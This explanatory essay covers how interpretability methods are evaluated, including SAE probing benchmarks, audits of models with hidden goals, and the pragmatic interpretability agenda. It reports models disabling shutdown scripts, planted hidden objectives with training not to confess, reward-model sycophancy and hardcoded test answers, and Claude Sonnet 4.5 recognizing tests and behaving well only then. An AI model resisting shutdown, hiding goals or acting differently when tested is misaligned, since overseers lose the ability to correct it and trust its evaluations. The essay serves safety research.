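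A good grouping should put heads close to others in their own group and far from the rest. The silhouette score, a standard measure of this, is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

for each head, where $a$ is its average distance to the other heads in its group and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other group. If $a$ is 0.2 and $b$ is 0.5, the score is 0.6. If the two are reversed, it is −0.6, which suggests that the head is in the wrong group.

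Averaged over all heads, random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18 on the five circuits tested. The human researchers' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and the agent's averaged between −0.13 and 0.07. The score evidently distinguishes human groupings from random ones, but even in the human groupings, the groups were only weakly separated.

The score depends only on how an agent groups the heads, so an agent could group them correctly and describe them all wrongly without losing points. It covers attention heads but not layers of neurons. It may also wrongly penalize grouping heads from different layers, which could do the same job but fail the swap because their inputs are encoded differently. The score doesn't solve the problem of memorization either, since a grouping recalled from a paper gets the same score as one discovered by experiment.

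Haklay and colleagues call the score a proof of concept. They report that it tended to be higher for groupings that agreed with the human ones, which they take as evidence that it captures something meaningful. The rank correlation was 0.74 for the circuit Claude had memorized, between 0.32 and 0.51 for three others, and close to zero for the fifth, which contains the doubtful previous-token head. On the circuit that predicts acronyms, the agent's best grouping scored 0.30 and the human one 0.16. Either the agent found a better grouping or the score is inaccurate for this circuit, and comparing the two groupings with the published answer can't show which is true.

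## Practical tasks as the measure of understanding

Haklay and colleagues found that an answer key made of published explanations can be wrong. Some researchers avoid using one by testing whether an interpretability method helps someone do a practical task, such as detecting harmful requests or finding a behavior deliberately hidden in a model. They can judge success without a list of the network's true features.

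The idea is older than SAEs. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguished three ways to evaluate explanations. In application-grounded evaluation, experts use the explanations in real work, such as diagnosing patients. In human-grounded evaluation, ordinary people use them for a simplified task, such as predicting a model's output. In functionally grounded evaluation, researchers compute a number that stands for the explanations' quality, without having anyone use them. L0 and explained variance are such numbers. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought these numbers most appropriate for kinds of model that experiments with people had already validated.

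In 2023 the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper complained that interpretability had produced few tools that engineers use, and called for tests of usefulness. One of his examples is a neuron that seems to detect dogs. If removing it makes the network fail on dogs, including unfamiliar kinds of dog picture, and on nothing else, the interpretation has helped someone control the network. Showing only that the neuron responds more to dogs than to other things isn't enough. Casper and colleagues planted hidden triggers in an image classifier and asked people to identify them with the help of nine methods. Even with the better methods, people identified fewer than half of the triggers on average.

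### A goal, a task and the simplest method

In December 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which is led by Neel Nanda and had invested heavily in SAEs, took a similar position. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the team no longer aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely. Instead, the team would work on problems that matter for making artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe, and measure its progress with practical tasks. It calls these "proxy tasks" because success at them stands for progress towards a goal that nobody can test yet.

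The process has four parts:

1. Choose a goal, such as stopping future models from behaving differently when someone tests them.
2. Find a task on today's models that tracks the goal, such as suppressing this behavior in a model that already shows it. The team's criterion is whether success would really convince you that you were closer to the goal.
3. Try the simplest methods first, and develop new ones only if those fail.
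4. Keep asking how the task could come apart from the goal, and change the task if it does.

The team's study of shutdown resistance illustrates the third step. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of math problems, and its instructions warned that the computer would shut down before it finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the instructions asked it to allow the shutdown. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by two instructions it couldn't both follow. When the team added that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied, and the team ended the investigation without examining its activations. The research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with the clearer instruction, so confusion may not explain every case.

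A practical task can also be a prediction that tests an explanation. If a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests, then removing that direction should make it comply. Google DeepMind wants such predictions to be about behavior rather than other interpretability concepts. On this view, finding that a latent has some effect and that its top examples look like "evaluation awareness" is weak evidence, because someone still has to trust the label. It is better evidence if a model resorts to blackmail more often when steered with a vector made from prompts about testing.

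### Why better reconstruction taught the team little

Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and found designs with less reconstruction error at a given sparsity. Perfect reconstruction would have been a clear success, but nobody expected to reach it. Nobody knew how low the error had to be, or what an SAE with slightly less error could do that the previous one could not. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the day after the announcement, Nanda recalled not having learned much in the first half of 2024.

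The team learned more by comparing SAEs with simpler methods on probing tasks. An ordinary linear probe is a classifier that can use every dimension of the activations, while an SAE probe uses only a few latents. The SAE probe has less information, so it should perform worse when there is plenty of good training data. The researchers hoped it would do better when data were scarce or misleading, because a probe restricted to a few meaningful concepts would be less likely to learn irrelevant patterns.

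In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this on 113 datasets, with questions such as whether a headline made the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. They scored probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 for guessing).

They also imitated how a practitioner would choose a probe. Someone with five ordinary kinds of probe will use whichever does best on validation data, so the question is whether adding SAE probes to the collection improves the final choice. Suppose the best ordinary probe scores 0.90 on the validation data and an SAE probe scores 0.91, so the practitioner picks the SAE probe. If the ordinary probe then scores 0.89 on new data and the SAE probe scores 0.87, having SAEs available made the result worse.

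With plenty of data, this procedure picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average performance fell slightly. SAE probes gave no consistent advantage when examples were few, one class was rare or some labels were wrong. They often did worse than ordinary probes when the test examples differed in kind from the training examples. One latent identified English sentences containing "living room" with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 on French translations because it is inactive on the French phrase.

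Two results looked like evidence for SAEs until Kantamneni and colleagues tested them against adequate baselines. When SAE probes could combine information from a whole text rather than use only its last token, they beat ordinary last-token probes on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. The figure fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes also had a good way to combine tokens. The researchers also found an SAE latent that identified grammatical errors in sentences labeled correct, but an ordinary probe could identify them too.

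Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported the Google DeepMind team's own test in March 2025. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts to detect users with harmful intentions, then tested them on 3,850 prompts from different sources. Some prompts contained jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to comply. Others looked harmful but weren't, such as a request to repeat harmful-looking text in capitals. Both kinds of prompt took different forms in the test set than in the training set.

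The linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the new kinds of prompt. A probe with a single SAE latent could not fit the training data. A probe with about 20 latents could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Further training of the SAEs on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction, which shows what information the SAE loses. A probe on the reconstruction scored only 0.002 lower than one on the original activations for familiar kinds of prompt, but 0.048 lower for new kinds. The SAE had lost information that mattered mainly on new kinds of prompt. Explained variance would not reveal this, because it counts all lost variation equally, whether or not the task depends on it.

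The SAEs did help reveal a flaw in the data. One of the latents that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks. The harmless dataset contained questions, while the harmful one contained only instructions, so a probe could have scored well just by detecting question marks. The team removed this and other accidental differences before the main test, which also helped the linear probe. Nanda concludes that SAEs are useful for finding hypotheses nobody had thought of, but perform worse than simpler methods when researchers already know which concept they want.

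### What a failed task says about a method

These results are harder to interpret as evidence about whether SAEs find a network's features. Smith and colleagues list several possible reasons for the failure. The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts badly or missed some of them. Or "harmful intent", as the people who labeled the data understood it, may not be a simple combination of a few concepts that the model uses, in which case even a perfect SAE could lose.

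Sam Marks of Anthropic made this objection in a discussion of the report. Marks expected that probes on a few latents might not generalize better even if an SAE had decomposed the activations perfectly. On this view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which is not really a claim about SAEs. Another commenter suggested that the model may have a concept of "schmarmful" intent, close but not identical to the human concept of harmful intent. An SAE that finds the model's concept will then perform worse than a probe trained on the human one, even though the SAE is the better choice for understanding the model.

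Kantamneni and colleagues concede much of this. They call probing performance "still a proxy metric" and accept that even a model's true features might help only a little. A commenter on *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing* also questioned the fairness of the comparison, because the study used the same layer for every dataset. If a model represents a concept with a few clean features at a different layer, this choice hurts sparse probes more than ordinary ones.

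Nanda replied to Marks that no single experiment had settled the matter. He said several tasks had gone badly, SAEs had other known defects, and most of the successes seemed contrived or were about discovery. If SAEs were as good as people had hoped, he argued, finding uses for them should be easier. That is a good reason for a team to work on something else, but it is weaker evidence about whether latents match features, since a correct description of a network can still be of little use for the tasks people have tried. The two sets of results also aren't fully independent, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both.

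### Looking for a hidden goal

Some tasks come closer to testing understanding. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave a model a hidden goal and asked other researchers to find it. The goal was to give answers that would score highly with the systems that grade models in training, even when this made the answers worse for users. For example, the model would add chocolate to unsuitable recipes because its training documents had described graders as favoring chocolate. Marks and colleagues also trained the model not to admit any of this.

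Four teams investigated the model without knowing its goal or how it had acquired that goal. Three of them found the goal, using methods that included SAEs, searches of the training data and attempts to trick the model into revealing it. The fourth team, which could query the model but had no access to its weights or training data, did not. This is a much better test of understanding than probing for a known concept, because the teams had to come up with the right hypothesis as well as confirm it, and someone who knew the goal could check their answer.

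But teams could succeed without looking inside the model. A small share of the training data consisted of suspicious documents about the graders, so a team could find the goal by searching for those documents. Google DeepMind praised the study but called some of the solutions little more than a fancy search by meaning, and doubted that they would work on a model that had acquired its goal naturally. Marks agreed that such a search was a good baseline, and took this as a sign that interpretability was less necessary for the task than it had seemed.

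Researchers can't repeat a game like this with the same players once the players know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the teams with an AI agent. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. The agent, which ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its behavior. An attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

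| What the agent could use besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, with another AI model writing varied openings | 58.0% |
| The model's guesses at what a user would write, with another AI model varying the setup | 53.2% |
| Forced openings for the model's replies, with another AI model writing them | 51.6% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

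The three best tools don't look inside the model. SAEs helped in some cases but gave little benefit on average. In one group of tests, the agent found a hidden bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts without extra tools and in 8 with SAEs. Two of the tools that only vary the prompts raised the number to 15.

A low success rate can also result from the agent's mistakes. For a model that cheats on programming problems by hardcoding the expected answers, the SAE surfaced latents about the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the agent missed the connection and asked generic questions about puzzles. The test therefore measures the method and the agent together, and a more capable agent might succeed more often with the same SAE.

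The results also depend heavily on how Sheshadri and colleagues hid the behavior. Some models learned it from documents that described it, others from conversations that demonstrated it. The researchers also used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the models not to confess. On the easiest group (documents with the weaker method), tools that use the model's internals raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the hardest group (conversations with the stronger method), these tools lowered it by 3.8 percentage points on average, and no tool of any kind improved it by more than 2.1 points. A researcher who had tested only the easiest group would have concluded that these tools help.

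Nobody knows which group most resembles a future model with a goal it learned by accident. *How to train your model organism* (2026) studied models with planted medical biases and found that a model's results on checks of its planted bias predicted how much the auditing tools revealed about it. Researchers therefore need to validate a model before using it to compare tools.

### An audit in which the model recognized the tests

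Google DeepMind introduces its approach with a real safety problem. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic ran its usual tests for misaligned behavior, such as blackmail, and found that the measured rate of misalignment had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests, and it chose the most ethical action to pass them.

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic responded with a very simple method. They recorded the model's activations on a single pair of prompts, one saying, roughly, that it was in a test and the other that it was talking to a real user. They subtracted one set of activations from the other to get a vector for test awareness, which they then subtracted from the model's activations while it took the tests. This partly suppressed the model's recognition of the tests, and the rate of misalignment rose to about 8%. SAEs did not beat this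 vector.

Google DeepMind presents the case as a success for practical interpretability, and it was one. It is also a clear example of a proxy metric failing. Anthropic wanted to know how often the model would misbehave in real use, and it measured how often the model misbehaved in tests. If a model misbehaves at a rate $m$ when it doesn't recognize a test, and recognizes a share $r$ of tests and behaves perfectly in those, the measured rate is

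$$(1 - r)\,m$$

Suppose one model misbehaves 4% of the time when it thinks nobody is testing it ($m = 4\%$) and never recognizes a test, so it scores 4%. Another has $m = 20\%$ but recognizes 95% of tests and behaves well on those, so it scores 1%. The second model ranks as safer, although its $m$ is five times as high.

The 8% is also a proxy. It may be too low, because the vector only partly suppressed test awareness. It may be too high if the vector also contains something related to misbehavior, so that subtracting the vector makes the model act worse for reasons unrelated to tests. Google DeepMind's team thought this second possibility unlikely here but recommends checking for it. One way is to steer with unrelated vectors of the same length and see whether misbehavior rises as much.

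### When a task stops tracking its goal

The most common objection to practical tasks is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure when people optimize it. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now". If the benchmark contains mostly such lies, the detector will get an excellent score and still miss a model that deceives people strategically.

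A practical task can also turn into an ordinary metric. SAEBench's unlearning score began as an experiment on whether SAEs could remove dangerous knowledge from a model better than simpler methods could, and they could not. The benchmark uses the same setup to rank SAEs against one another, so an SAE can rank first and still do worse than the simpler methods.

The team's remedy is to stress-test its own tasks regularly, for instance on different kinds of data, and to replace a task once it no longer tracks the goal. This is sensible, but it depends on someone noticing that the task has stopped tracking the goal. Anthropic had an unusually clear hint, because a rate of exactly 0% was hard to believe. If test awareness had spread gradually and the measured rate had fallen from 8% to 6% to 4% over three models, the trend would have looked like steady progress on safety. The wide range of models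 in *AuditBench* is a partial safeguard, since a tool that exploits a quirk of one kind of training will probably fail on models trained another way.

### Control without an explanation

Joshi and colleagues raise a different objection, directed at Google DeepMind's position by name. They argue that success on a task is evidence about the future only if it rules out explanations that would also succeed on this task but fail on the real goal. The latent for "living room" illustrates this. A latent that tracks the phrase and one that tracks the idea of a living room get the same score on English sentences, so the English data could not show which one the researchers had. The difference appeared only when they switched to French.

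The same applies to steering. If adding a vector reliably makes a model more polite, people can use it to control politeness. This doesn't show that the model has an internal variable for politeness, or that the vector represents it. The vector may mix several concepts, or it may push the model into an unusual state that happens to produce polite text. Joshi and colleagues would want evidence that the vector works on other kinds of text and affects little besides politeness.

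They also argue that different tasks require different amounts of knowledge. To classify texts, a researcher only needs to know that some combination of activations separates the classes. Steering requires finding the group of directions that carries a concept, and editing one fact without disturbing others requires finding the individual directions within that group. A probe that classifies well is therefore weak evidence that someone could edit the model.

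Google DeepMind would presumably reply that Lindsey's team repaired the audit despite a very incomplete understanding of Sonnet 4.5, and it says outright that deep understanding isn't necessary for useful work. That claim seems right for the audit of one model, where researchers could check the vector's effect directly. It is less convincing for suppressing test awareness in future models, the goal the task was supposed to represent, because whether the method will work there depends on why it worked this time.

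### Discoveries nobody planned

Critics also object that important discoveries rarely begin with a task. Newton could hardly have said in advance what a theory of motion would be good for, or promised results within ten years. Google DeepMind accepts that this may be true and reports disagreement within the team about how much undirected research the field needs. The team argues that the field will probably have plenty of such research anyway, because researchers are drawn to questions that satisfy their curiosity, so one more researcher is likely to do more good by working on a practical task.

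*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* defends the field's record by listing findings that turned out to be useful. In 2013, a method for showing what an image network responds to helped its inventors build the best image classifier of the time. More recently, the discovery of induction heads, which help language models continue a pattern they have seen before, led to better versions of a rival kind of network. These examples show that a team which judged each finding only by its immediate use would have missed some valuable ones, though a defender of the field chose them, so they don't show how often research driven by curiosity leads to something useful.

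Judging methods by today's tasks could also undervalue those that people will need later. In the discussion with Marks, another commenter granted that researchers can currently answer many questions about why a model did something without looking inside it, but thought this might change. If it does, methods that lose to simple prompting now could become necessary, and researchers would need to have developed them by then. Google DeepMind's team doesn't want ambitious reverse-engineering to stop, but it wants people to judge such work by what it makes possible, not by approximation error.

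The team recommends choosing a setting where something interesting is likely to turn up, exploring it freely for a fixed time, ideally about two weeks, and then looking for a task that could confirm the result. One project it supervised began as a study of why models make things up. The researchers came across latents that seemed to be active only when the model knew facts about the person or thing in question. They then tested this objectively by steering with the latents, and could make the model invent an answer or claim not to know one.

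Lindsey puts even less weight on tasks during the research. As Google DeepMind describes it, Lindsey's team takes an interesting question, tries many methods and follows its curiosity until it understands what is going on. The team finds objective tasks useful as a final check but is wary of focusing on them earlier. The work on Sonnet 4.5 began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. When they did, the model blackmailed people more often.

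That project also shows why setting a target early can do harm. Several vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests, but not all of them increased blackmail. If the researchers had searched for the vector that produced the most blackmail, they might have found one that simply causes blackmail, and they would have learned nothing about how the model behaves when it believes a situation is real. They could use the amount of blackmail as evidence only because they had not optimized for it.

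Another project of Lindsey's began with the vague question of what a model's "assistant" character is. The researchers spent a month or two without a clear goal before they found a direction that seemed to represent it. They then had a task, which was to test whether holding the model at a high value along this direction made it harder to jailbreak. Google DeepMind's team thinks the researchers might have made no progress if they had looked for a task from the start. But it thinks this exploratory style succeeded partly because the researchers had unusually good judgment and partly because they had early access to new models, in which there is a lot left to find. It doesn't expect most researchers to have either advantage.
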